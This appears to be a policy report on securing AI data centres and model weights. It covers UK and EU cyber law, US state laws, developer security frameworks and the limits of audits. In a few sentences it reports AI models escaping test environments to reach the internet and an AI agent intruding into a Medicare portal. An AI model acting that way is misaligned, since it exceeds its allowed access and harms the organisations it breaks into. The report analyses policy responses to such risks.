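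Suppose a hospital needs an AI service that runs in one Tier III data centre, with an expected 1.6 hours of downtime a year. The operator could upgrade the building to Tier IV, reducing the expected downtime to 26 minutes, or the hospital could add a second supplier at another Tier III site. If the two sites' failures were unrelated, both would be down together for about one second a year. If both suppliers used the same model, a bad update could stop them at the same time. Neither measure would help if the hospital lost its own internet connection. For that, it would need staff trained to follow a paper procedure.

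Protecting functions therefore puts part of the responsibility on the hospital, which knows what it uses the AI for. The data centre operator often does not know, and confidential computing makes it harder to find out. But somebody has to trace each function through software companies, model developers and cloud providers to the machines. Protecting an asset is much simpler to organise, and is the only option when no other site could do the work.

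### Four difficult cases

A cluster used only for training would usually not meet the American definition. If it were destroyed, the developer would lose a lot of money, but hospitals and banks would continue to use the models already in service. The main danger to the public is theft of the model weights, which would leave the cluster working and so cause no "incapacity or destruction". The cluster fits the British definition more easily, because stealing the weights is a form of "compromise" that could damage national security. A country that wants to protect training sites from spies would do better to write security rules for them than to classify them as critical infrastructure, a label meant for services that must not stop.

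An AI data centre that serves hospitals may qualify as critical infrastructure, depending on what the hospitals use it for. If they only use it to draft letters, doctors can type their own during a week-long outage. But an outage could delay treatment within hours if the site helps to read urgent scans for dozens of hospitals that no longer employ enough radiologists. The size of a site is a poor guide to how critical it is. In June 2024 a ransomware attack on Synnovis, a company little known outside the health service that ran blood tests for London hospitals, led to the postponement of more than 10,000 outpatient appointments.

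A cryptocurrency mining site converted to AI might become critical infrastructure without looking any different from outside. Bitcoin miners can stop at any time because other miners keep the network running, so their sites often have little backup power. If the owner installs AI chips and rents them to a developer for training, the site is still not critical. If the developer later uses the same chips to answer requests from an ambulance service, an essential function will depend on a building designed to tolerate interruptions. Officials would need to review the site when its use changes, but they might not learn of the change unless the operator or the ambulance service was required to report it.

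The last case is a foreign site on which a country relies. The American definition covers assets vital to the United States and does not require them to be in the country. American officials once kept a list of critical foreign sites, including undersea cable landings and mines, which WikiLeaks published in 2010. But a government has little power over such places. Britain could not exempt a data centre in Virginia from an American power cut, or send inspectors to it without permission. The owner's government may not have clear duties either. The American Security Project found no legal framework that sets out what the United States owes to American-linked AI sites abroad, or who is liable if a conflict disrupts them, as one did in the Gulf. A country can still protect the functions that depend on the site, for instance by requiring its hospitals to keep a smaller open-weight model on domestic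 machines for the most urgent work.

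## Legal duties on data centre operators in Britain and the European Union

Britain designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in 2024. The designation gave their operators no new duties, but the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would. The bill would add data centres to the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 (the NIS Regulations), which already cover larger cloud providers. The European Union's NIS2 directive has required member states to impose comparable duties since October 2024.

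The Bill is not yet law, so British operators do not yet have to comply with its data centre duties. The government introduced it in November 2025 and the Commons passed it on 16 June 2026, according to UK Parliament's official list of the Bill's stages, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. The Lords then amended it, and the Commons considered their amendments on 24 November. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the Lords were due to return to the Bill on 7 December. Both Houses must agree on one text before it can receive Royal Assent, and ministers must then make further regulations to bring the data centre duties into force.

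*British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026) reports that peers defeated the government twice in October, voting for regular reviews of whether the law is working and for a register of foreign powers that threaten Britain's cyber security. *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (Ayes and Noes, 2026) records that the Commons rejected Lords Amendment 108 by 260 votes to 98. The amendment was probably one of these two changes, and neither seems likely to affect what data centre operators must do.

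### The evidence that operators do too little

The UK government set out its case in a December 2023 consultation, *Protecting and enhancing the security and resilience of UK data infrastructure*. It argued that an operator pays the whole cost of a spare generator or a better lock, while much of the loss from an outage falls on its customers and the people who depend on them. Customers also find it hard to inspect a site and compare it with a cheaper one, so an operator that spends more on protection may not win more business.

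That argument is sound in theory, but the published figures only partly support it. Clark cites government estimates that outages cost the industry low single-digit billions of pounds a year, and cost customers £0.7 billion in lost productivity in 2019. If "the industry" means the operators, they lose more than their customers do and already have a strong reason to prevent outages. A better test would compare what operators spend on resilience with the total losses that extra spending would prevent, but nobody seems to have published that comparison.

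The government's main example also has limits as evidence, because it shows how much harm an outage can do but not that commercial operators neglect their buildings. In the heatwave of July 2022, two data centres serving a London NHS trust failed. Most clinical computer systems at three hospitals stopped working, and the trust had to spend an unplanned £1.4 million on technology. But the trust owned the data centres and already had duties under the NIS Regulations as a health provider. The data centres were also almost certainly too small to meet the Bill's threshold for in-house sites.

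Market concentration is a better reason for regulation. Ten operators earn 80% of the sector's revenue and control two thirds of its working capacity. A hospital can ask its supplier about backup power but cannot find out how many other hospitals, banks and councils depend on the same building, whereas a regulator could.

### Which British sites the Bill covers

As introduced, the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) covers a data centre that serves other organisations if its computing equipment can draw at least 1 MW. The threshold is 10 MW for an in-house data centre, which the Bill calls an "enterprise" one. Both thresholds refer to the maximum power available to the equipment, even if it draws less. A group of buildings can count as one data centre, which should stop operators from avoiding the law by dividing a campus into small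 halls.

A site counts as in-house only if its owner or manager uses it solely to provide computing to their own business. If the owner of a 5 MW in-house site rents a few racks to another company, the lower threshold applies and the whole site comes under the law.

In Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026), the minister says the thresholds cover the sites whose disruption could do the most damage, while sparing smaller operators. A threshold in megawatts is easy to check, but a 9 MW in-house site falls outside these duties regardless of what it is used for.

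The intelligence agencies' own data centres are exempt. Commercial sites are also exempt to the extent that they process "secret" or "top secret" material for the government. An AI data centre for classified work would therefore follow separate rules.

Ofcom, the communications regulator, would supervise the sector. The original Bill had it share the job with the technology secretary, but the government proposed in committee that Ofcom should do it alone. Ofcom could demand information, interview staff and enter buildings. Operators would have three months to register, and would at first have to give only their name, address, directors and contact details. They would not have to report how many AI chips a site holds or who uses them, although ministers could add to the list later.

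### What operators would have to do

The central duty is to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to manage risks to the computer systems the service relies on, and to limit the effects of incidents so that the service continues. In practice, "appropriate" means suited to the risk, and "proportionate" means that the benefit justifies the cost and disruption. A second power route might be proportionate for a site that runs hospital systems but excessive for one that only trains models.

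This flexibility suits a sector whose sites vary so much, but an operator cannot tell from the phrase alone whether it complies. A statutory code of practice is meant to add detail. Lord Clement-Jones proposed a clearer test in an amendment listed in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be moved in Grand Committee* (2026). An operator certified under a recognised standard, such as ISO 27001, would be presumed to comply unless the regulator had reason to think otherwise. The presumption would cover only the systems that the certificate covers, so a company could not rely on it for sensitive systems it had left out of the audit.

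The duty mainly covers the building's own systems, such as cooling controls and door locks, because the Bill defines a data centre service as providing a physical structure with its power, cooling, security and other supporting equipment. The law firm Gowling WLG likewise tells operators that the requirements focus on their own networks. A tenant's servers, and any model weights on them, are mostly the tenant's responsibility.

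At a British site organised like Stargate Abilene, the building operator would answer to Ofcom. The cloud provider would answer to the Information Commission, the data protection regulator, which also supervises cloud companies under the NIS Regulations. The AI developer might answer to neither. If there were a fire, the building operator and the cloud provider could each report it to their own regulator. A theft of model weights might go unreported if each company thought another was responsible for reporting it.

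An operator would have to send Ofcom a first notice within 24 hours of becoming aware of a reportable incident, and a full report within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. The notice would need to include only the operator's name, the service affected and brief details of the incident. The report would have to cover the incident's timing, nature and effects, as far as the operator knows them. The NCSC would receive copies of both.

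The current rules generally require an incident to be reported only when it disrupts a service. Capacity Media's *New UK cybersecurity bill targets data centres, MSPs & supply chains* explains that the government wanted spyware and data theft to be reported even when the service keeps running. For data centres, the Bill also covers incidents that "could have had" a significant impact. In an amendment published by UK Parliament, Baroness Neville-Jones proposed deleting those words.

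Near misses are worth reporting because an incident at one site may alert others to a faulty controller. But almost any fault "could have" become serious. If a generator failed to start in a monthly test while the grid was working, the operator would have to guess whether to report it to Ofcom. Regulations will define what counts as significant, and much of the cost of the duty depends on that definition.

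Operators would also have to work out which customers an incident has probably harmed, and tell them. This duty comes after the full report, so the notice could arrive more than three days after the incident began. That may be too late, since AWS lost its second zone in the United Arab Emirates only 17 hours after its first in March 2026. Operators would be free to warn customers earlier, and a good operator would do so.

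Customers may not believe the warning either, since companies and fraudsters both ask people to change their passwords. Business Quarter cites a survey for Exclaimer in which 46% of British adults said they had doubted whether a message was genuine. Exclaimer has a commercial interest because it sells email software, but its advice to agree on a trusted channel beforehand is sensible and cheap.

As introduced, the Bill allowed fines of up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, for more serious breaches. The limit for lesser breaches was £10 million or 2%. An operator that kept breaking the rules could also face daily fines. The turnover percentage matters for the largest companies because £17 million is less than a thousandth of what Abilene cost to build.

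### Banning risky suppliers

In August 2026 the UK government proposed new powers over suppliers, including a potential ban on buying from those it considers risky (Woollacott, 2026, *UK gov floats new essential services measures*). Under the amendments tabled for the Lords committee, ministers would first make regulations listing the organisations, or kinds of organisation, they could direct. They could then give any of these a "vendor-related direction" if a supplier's goods or services posed a national security risk and the direction was necessary and proportionate.

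The order could forbid a data centre operator to install certain equipment, or require the operator to remove or modify equipment already installed. Such an order is more precise than a list of banned companies. For example, if a battery controller were dangerous because of its remote updates, a minister could order the operator to disconnect the controller from the internet but allow the operator to keep the batteries.

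A second power would let ministers require organisations to refer certain purchases to them in advance. Checking a part before an operator installs it is far cheaper than removing it afterwards. But the checks could be slow, because the regulations could let ministers extend or pause their own deadline, and a long pause over one batch of switchgear might delay an entire site.

Secrecy is the most serious concern. Ministers would normally have to consult the operator and the supplier, publish a notice of each order and report the number of orders to Parliament every year. But on national security grounds, they could skip the consultation, withhold their reasons and leave details out of the notice. A supplier might lose its British customers without learning why. Lord Clement-Jones proposed letting companies appeal to a tribunal against penalties and against findings that they had broken an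 order. The tribunal would decide whether the government was right, whereas a court on judicial review mainly decides whether it acted lawfully. This right of appeal would be a reasonable safeguard, since closed hearings can protect secret evidence.

### AI incidents and companies abroad

The Bill had no part specifically about AI when the government introduced it. In October 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised amendments on "loss-of-control" risks, the danger that an AI system acts outside its operators' control (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). His promise followed several cases in which advanced models broke into real organisations' systems during tests. The amendments would cover the reporting of serious incidents and near misses, and allow proper reviews afterwards.

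The government tabled an amendment on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it is meant to help the government understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with the details left to later regulations and a consultation. The government also proposed to share information abroad only with the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, Britain's intelligence alliance with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. There is good reason to restrict who sees incident reports, because they describe weaknesses that other attackers could use.

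Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that the reporting scheme would depend on which organisations it covered and how it defined an incident. Baker also pointed out that an OpenAI agent's intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal took months to detect and disclose. A 24-hour deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident does not shorten the time taken to detect it. Palo Alto Networks sells monitoring tools, but Baker is right that companies need a duty to monitor as well as a duty to report.

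The amendment's reach is more contentious. Smith (2026) argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the amendment would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to test their models and punish those that refuse. The law could cover a foreign developer as a "critical supplier" if a British energy company or data centre used the developer's model.

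Under the original critical supplier clause, regulators can designate a supplier only if it deals directly with the regulated company and an incident affecting its own systems could disrupt an essential service, with a significant effect on the economy or daily life. Regulators have to consider whether the customer could switch to another supplier and whether its own duties already control the risk, and they have to give reasons and hear the supplier's objections. A developer that only publishes open weights would be hard to designate on these terms, because a failure of its servers would not affect copies that others had already downloaded. The October amendment may be wider, and the later regulations could widen it further.

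Smith objects that the government introduced such broad powers at the last substantive stage, when Parliament had little time to examine them. This is a strong point, and the promised consultation only partly answers it, because Parliament usually cannot amend regulations. Smith also argues that Britain depends on foreign models and that more regulation could delay them. He cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the European Union. These figures show that delays happen, but they are weak evidence about the effect of this Bill, which was not in force, and developers may have held models back because of privacy or consumer law.

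Britain probably could not enforce such an order abroad. It can fine a foreign developer that has British offices or customers, but it cannot send inspectors into a data centre in Texas without American cooperation. A developer that objected to the order could also withdraw its model from the British market.

Some politicians want stronger powers in Britain. *Alex Sobel's amendment* proposed letting ministers order the shutdown of a data centre, or of AI systems in it, during an AI emergency. According to Howse (2026), in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, ministers were also exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security.

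Switching off a whole building would be quick, but it might cut off a hospital that uses other machines there. Stopping one model would do less damage, but the building operator may not know which machines run it, and copies may be running elsewhere. A shutdown power would be much more useful if the cloud provider had to keep a current record of where each customer's work runs and practised stopping it.

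The Lords National Resilience Committee, by contrast, complained that the Bill covers too little. Martin reports that it told ministers to widen the scope of cyber regulation and give regulators the resources to enforce it. Ofcom will be new to this work, and to be able to question an operator's judgement it will need to hire people who understand chillers and switchgear as well as networks.

### The duties under NIS2

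NIS2 is a directive, so it binds companies through the national laws that put it into effect. Member states had until 17 October 2024 to pass these laws, and many were late. The European Commission sent formal warnings to 19 of the 27 in May 2025.

The directive covers "data centre service providers" based on the size of the company rather than the electrical capacity of the site. Providers must manage risks from all hazards, including hacking, fires and power failures, and protect the physical surroundings of their systems. The required measures include backups, supplier checks, access controls, staff training and, where appropriate, encryption. Senior managers must approve the measures, and national law must make it possible to hold those managers liable for failures.

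| | Britain (the Bill as introduced) | European Union (NIS2) |
|---|---|---|
| What brings a provider in | At least 1 MW available for computing | Generally 50 staff, or turnover and balance sheet both above €10 million |
| In-house data centres | Covered from 10 MW | Left out |
| First notice | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Fuller report | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Final report | Not required | Within a month of the fuller report |
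| Highest fines | £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover | A maximum of at least €10 million or 2% for large providers |

An implementing regulation of October 2024, which applies directly in every member state, sets out these general duties in detail for data centre, cloud and some other digital companies. For example, it requires providers to protect their sites from power failures, consider duplicate supplies and arrange for emergency deliveries such as fuel. Many of its requirements apply only "where appropriate", but a company that decides one is not appropriate must record why. An inspector can then challenge the reasoning, which is an advantage over a bare duty to be proportionate.

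The regulation also defines a significant incident, which Britain has not yet done. A data centre provider must report if its service becomes completely unavailable, if availability is limited for more than an hour, if suspected malicious action compromises data connected with the service, or if someone compromises physical access to the site. Any company covered by the regulation must also report an incident that causes, or could cause, the theft of its trade secrets. An operator can apply most of these tests quickly and without legal advice.

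The Critical Entities Resilience directive deals with sabotage, natural disasters and other physical threats. It requires member states to identify the critical organisations in 11 sectors, including digital infrastructure. But Article 8 exempts digital infrastructure, banking and financial markets from the directive's main duties on risk assessments, resilience plans and incident reports. EU legislators wanted to avoid duplicating NIS2, which already covers physical as well as digital risks for these companies.

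Governments still have to include digital infrastructure in their national risk assessments and identify its critical companies, which then count as "essential" under NIS2 whatever their size. The directive gives critical organisations a way to request background checks on people in sensitive jobs, including criminal records from other member states. Because of the exemption, data centre operators do not get this from the directive, though a member state can choose to provide it. More governments should do so, because European data protection law tightly restricts private checks on criminal records.

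The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act has not yet changed any of these duties. The Commission announced it in April 2025 as part of a plan to at least triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years, partly by simplifying permits. As of early December 2026 it was not law, and the European Parliament and the member states still had to agree on a text. The Act may matter for security mainly through the conditions attached to faster permits. A developer that wants to build quickly would probably agree to protect model weights strongly in return, much as developers accept conditions for an early grid connection.

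### A stolen model at a 200 MW training campus

Suppose an AI developer owns a 200 MW data centre campus, uses all of it to train its own models and sells no hosting. An intruder copies the weights of an unreleased model without interrupting training.

In Britain, the Bill would cover the campus. The developer owns it and uses it only for its own business, so it is an in-house data centre, and its capacity is 20 times the 10 MW threshold for such sites. If the site did not meet the definition of in-house, the 1 MW threshold would apply instead. The location of the developer's head office makes no difference.

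Whether the developer has to report the theft is less certain. The copying is an "incident", because the NIS Regulations define the security of a system to include the confidentiality of its data. To be reportable, it must also have had, or have been capable of having, a significant effect of one of three kinds:

- *An effect on the continuity of the data centre service.* There was none, and copying files would not normally cause one.
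- *An effect on the operation or security of the systems that the service relies on.* This depends on the thief's route. Tampering with the door controls would probably count. Breaking into the training software might not, because the chips are what the building houses, and the building can work without them.
- *Any other significant impact in the United Kingdom.* The theft of a leading model by a hostile state could well qualify as a threat to national security. The theft of an old model no better than a free one probably would not.

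A cautious developer would report the theft of a valuable model under the third heading. It would have 24 hours to tell Ofcom about the theft and 72 hours, counted from the same point, to explain how it happened and its likely effects, including those abroad. It would have no hosting customers to notify. But a developer that wanted to hide the theft could argue that the impact was not "significant" because it was mostly commercial or mostly outside Britain, and Ofcom would struggle to prove it wrong until the regulations define the term.

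In the European Union, the same campus falls outside NIS2's data centre rules. Recital 35, in the directive's explanatory preamble, states that a data centre service does not include an in-house corporate data centre that a company owns and operates for its own purposes. Recitals are not binding as articles are, but courts use them to interpret the articles, and this one is clear. Unless the developer is covered for some other reason, it has no reporting duties under NIS2.

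Regulators might treat the developer as a cloud provider if it also sold access to its models over the internet from rented servers elsewhere. In that case, NIS2 would cover the campus too, because it requires a covered company to protect the systems it uses for its operations as well as those that serve customers. Secret weights are almost certainly a trade secret, since their secrecy makes them valuable and the developer takes steps to maintain it. Under NIS2, the developer would have to report their theft within 24 hours, again within 72, and finally about a month later. The EU AI Act also places a separate security duty on developers of the most capable models.

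Britain could make clear in its coming regulations that the theft of an advanced model's weights counts as a significant impact, whichever system the thief used. The EU already has suitable wording on trade secrets, but it would have to extend NIS2 to very large data centres that companies run for their own use. A 10 MW threshold, like Britain's, would cover the big training campuses and exclude most companies' server rooms.

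## Security duties on AI developers and how they are checked

Data centre rules bind the company that runs the building, but the AI developer usually decides who may handle the model weights. A popular model also runs at many sites, so a rule for one building protects only the copies held there.

A duty on the developer covers every copy of the model, including those on laptops and in rented data centres abroad. But the developer may not own any of the machines, in which case it has to pass the duty on through contracts, for instance by reserving the right to inspect the cloud provider's sites. A small developer may lack the bargaining power to obtain this right.

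### The European duty

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, so the duty covers the data centre even if someone else owns it. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. The duty began in August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater.

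Article 55 partly closes the gap that NIS2 leaves for training campuses that developers own and use themselves. But the Act's preamble excludes models used purely for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others, as long as people's rights are not affected. A developer that kept its best model in-house to automate AI research might argue that Article 55 does not require it to protect that model, although this is the kind of model the SL5 Task Force has in mind.

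"Adequate" is as vague as Britain's "appropriate and proportionate", but a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, makes it somewhat more specific. Providers can demonstrate compliance with the Act by signing the code (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta still has the legal duty but must demonstrate compliance to the Commission in another way.

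Each company that signs the security chapter sets a "security goal", which names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state. The company then takes measures to meet the goal, such as:

- keeping a register of every device and location that holds the weights
- encrypting the weights in storage and in transit
- admitting only necessary staff to data centres, and inspecting the sites for unauthorised people and devices
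- arranging independent security reviews and simulated attacks.

A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same purpose. It can also leave out any model less capable than one whose weights are already public.

The code's main weakness is its security goal, which requires companies to consider other attackers they expect but does not explicitly require protection against states. A developer could therefore aim for roughly SL3, the level RAND designed to protect against criminal groups and insiders, and argue that this is adequate.

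A company that signed the code must report a serious security breach, including theft of model weights, to the Commission's AI Office within five days. NIS2 requires a first notice sooner, within 24 hours, but the code clearly covers thefts that do not interrupt a service.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must include how the developer secures unreleased model weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. "Unreleased" probably covers the weights of a model that the public can use only through the developer's servers.

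The law sets no minimum level of security. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer faces fines of up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although what counts as a violation is legally unclear. Because the fines depend on what the framework promises, developers have a reason to write vague ones. A developer that promises "industry-standard protections" can nearly always claim to have kept its promise, which is harder if it has promised to stop criminal groups. The fines are also small for large companies. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum for one violation is 0.2% of that revenue.

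SB 53's reporting duty is even weaker for theft. Developers must report unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their removal, only if it results in death or injury. When a theft is discovered, it will rarely be known to have hurt anyone, so a foreign state could steal a developer's best model without the developer having to tell California.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments in 2026, it largely follows the Californian law, so large developers must publish how they secure their model weights. They will have 72 hours to report what the law defines as a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the developers. Neither state sets security requirements for the data centre building.

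### The federal framework for covered models

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created a voluntary scheme for "covered frontier models". The National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyber-attacks. Developers can ask the government whether a model qualifies, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get access, and help choose those partners. The order explicitly rules out using the section that covers this scheme to create a mandatory licence for new models.

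The order's section on models mentions security only where it requires government access to come with suitable protection against hackers, insiders and misuse of intellectual property. These terms protect a model that officials are examining, but they do not set a standard for the developer's own data centre. They matter most if the government receives a copy of the weights, because the weights could then be stolen from its computers too. Officials could avoid the extra copy by sending questions to the developer's servers, but the developer could then see what they were testing.

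*Cyber Strategy at the AI Frontier*, by the law firm Sidley, advises companies to decide in advance who may agree to government access and what protections must be in place first. The scheme may also be less voluntary than it looks. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, reports that in June the administration used export controls to force two Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos, out of public access. A developer that knows the government can do this has a strong reason to cooperate.

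Officials reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not publish it, so outsiders cannot tell whether the final version has stricter security terms. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests keeping the detailed tests classified but publishing a simpler threshold, based on computing power or capability, so developers know when to expect a review.

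### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI). The accord creates no legal duties, though President Trump called it morally binding, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). It has four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board.

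The companies and the White House agreed dates on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place for those controls |
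| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance |

No deadline exists for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet the December date by signing a contract.

The accord's controls are mainly about what models do. Companies should monitor dangerous capabilities and stop models from breaking into other systems. Mascellino's account of the four layers does not mention weight theft, buildings or power. The accord's most direct connection to infrastructure is the risk that a model might escape from a test. Anthropic reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems. A test network with no outside connection would have prevented this, and would also make it harder to steal weights.

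The signatories are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle have not signed, although they run many of the machines that hold the signatories' models. An auditor hired by OpenAI could examine OpenAI's own controls, but would need Oracle's cooperation to examine the servers at Abilene.

### What five developers promise

The companies' documents contain more information than the American laws do about the attackers that developers expect to stop. Companies revise these documents often, so the table gives the date of each version.

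| Developer and version | Attackers named | When stronger protection begins |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Criminals, corporate spies, most employees, and states' untargeted hacking | When a model could significantly help people with basic training to make chemical or biological weapons |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No particular grade | Before release of a model with "High" capability, and during development of one with "Critical" capability |
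| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Those that SL2, SL3 or SL4 covers, depending on the model | SL2 for weapons and hacking risks, SL3 when AI greatly speeds up AI research, SL4 when it can automate that research |
| Meta, February 2025 | No particular grade | When Meta rates a model "high" or "critical" risk, it withholds release and restricts access |
| xAI, August 2025 | A "motivated non-state actor" | No later stage |

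None of the five frameworks claims to stop the most capable states. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has the clearest scale because it uses RAND's levels, but it presents them as recommendations. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* promises security at its critical level only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", which would excuse almost any shortfall. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* has a testable target but no plan for models that a state might want to steal.

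Anthropic introduced its present protections, called ASL-3, in May 2025 with the model Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). Eight days earlier, it had narrowed the standard so that it no longer required protection against "sophisticated insiders", a group that includes the employees best placed to steal a model, those with lasting access to the systems that process its weights.

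Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections. It recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" across the industry for models that could replace rare experts in designing new biological weapons, or that could automate AI research, but does not commit Anthropic to reach that level alone. For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic's own plans include researching unusually strong security and keeping central logs of all critical development work. Anthropic describes the goals in its separate safety roadmap as "not hard commitments".

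Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. In earlier versions, it promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. It now argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. For model theft, the strength of this argument depends on how far ahead the developer is. If three companies have equally dangerous models, a thief will take the worst-protected one, and better security at the other two achieves little. The argument does not apply to a company whose model is six months ahead, because a thief can get those capabilities nowhere else.

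OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical threshold, but the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the 2025 version had not yet specified what those safeguards would be. In 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, while it strengthened safeguards and prepared a new version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. That OpenAI accepted this delay suggests that the framework had some force. The pause also shows why a developer should specify safeguards before it needs them.

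A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, addresses SB 53 and the European code together. Many large developers will probably do the same, which could make the stricter European requirements the practical minimum in America too.

### A study of the promises

In December 2025 Stelling and colleagues, current or former staff of the non-profit SaferAI, published scores for 12 companies' frameworks. They used 65 weighted criteria, based on how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. For each criterion, they gave every company a score, quotations, reasons and suggested improvements.

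Their ideal framework pairs a measurable danger with a measurable protection. For example, a developer might promise that if a model passes a set test of weapons knowledge, it will move the model's weights to a system that outside testers have failed to breach. If the developer cannot provide the protection, it pauses. Readers can then predict what the developer will do and check whether it did.

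The real frameworks scored poorly. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. Security is part of a category called risk treatment, where the median was 21% and combining the best practices would also have given 54%. That category also includes safeguards against misuse and evidence that a model is safe, so its scores give only a rough idea of how the companies compare on security.

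Several of the broader findings apply to theft. Companies often used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development, or promised to develop protections later without specifying them. Some had weakened earlier commitments without clearly explaining why. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues warned that measuring risk against competitors could let the whole industry lower its standards. Two months later, Anthropic made the commitments in its policy depend more on its rivals.

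The study scores companies' documents and does not measure how well they protect their weights, so a company with excellent security and a short document would score badly. The scoring also took judgement, and the criteria follow an earlier proposal that some of the same researchers helped write. Even so, the low scores are good evidence that outsiders could not hold most of these companies to their promises, because doing so depends on how the promises are written.

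### Self-declaration, audit and testing

The cheapest form of assurance is self-declaration, in which the developer states that it meets its own standard. Under an earlier policy, Anthropic itself judged whether it was "highly protected against non-state attackers". A declaration can show what the company intends, and it is more useful when the law penalises false declarations, as SB 53 does. But the company has an interest in a favourable answer, and its security team may have missed weaknesses.

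An audit compares a site with a list of controls. The auditor reads the policy, interviews staff and examines samples of records. Suppose a rule requires two people to approve every download of the weights, and one approval in 20 breaks the rule. A random sample of 60 approvals has a 95% chance of including at least one breach. If only one approval in 1,000 breaks the rule, the same sample has about a 6% chance, even though a spy needs only one bad approval to download the weights. Audits are therefore much more likely to find careless habits than a rare, deliberate breach.

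The result also depends on who conducts the audit and what it covers. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the White House Accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An audit firm might approve controls it helped design, and the audit might leave out the training cluster, as ISO 27001 allows. Desai proposes minimum qualifications, disclosure of business ties and a clear statement of what the audit excluded. Desai's company sells such audits and would gain from formal qualifications, but the proposed safeguards are ordinary in financial auditing.

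In adversarial testing, skilled people try to break in. This can reveal weaknesses that checking a list of controls would miss, such as a forgotten maintenance account that gives access to the checkpoint store. If the testers copy a dummy file from where the weights would be stored, they have proved that the defences can fail.

A failed test attack is harder to interpret than a successful one. If ten equally capable teams independently try and all fail, the true chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Real testers are also weaker than the worst attackers. A team with two months and a budget of $1 million resembles a criminal group rather than a state. Laws and contracts normally bar testers from bribing staff, threatening families or sabotaging a chip factory. A credible test of SL4 or SL5 would therefore need help from an intelligence agency, which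 knows state methods that private testers do not.

Testing one protection also provides little evidence about another. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system that looks for ways around the filters that block questions about biological and chemical weapons. In October 2026, the company judged that it had met its goal for the system to perform at least as well as the people in its reward programme for finding such weaknesses. This result is evidence about the company's protection against misuse by customers, but not about its protection against theft.

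The best combination seems to be for developers to declare which attackers they aim to withstand, for a yearly audit to check that the promised controls work, and for testers with resources reasonably close to those attackers' to test the defences. Passing an audit should not entitle a company to claim protection against states, because no ordinary audit measures that.

### Publishing a claim without helping a thief

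An attacker could learn from a detailed security report which rooms lack cameras and which alarms to avoid, but if the report is secret, the public cannot judge whether the developer is telling the truth. Some details do have to stay secret, though fewer than companies might suggest.

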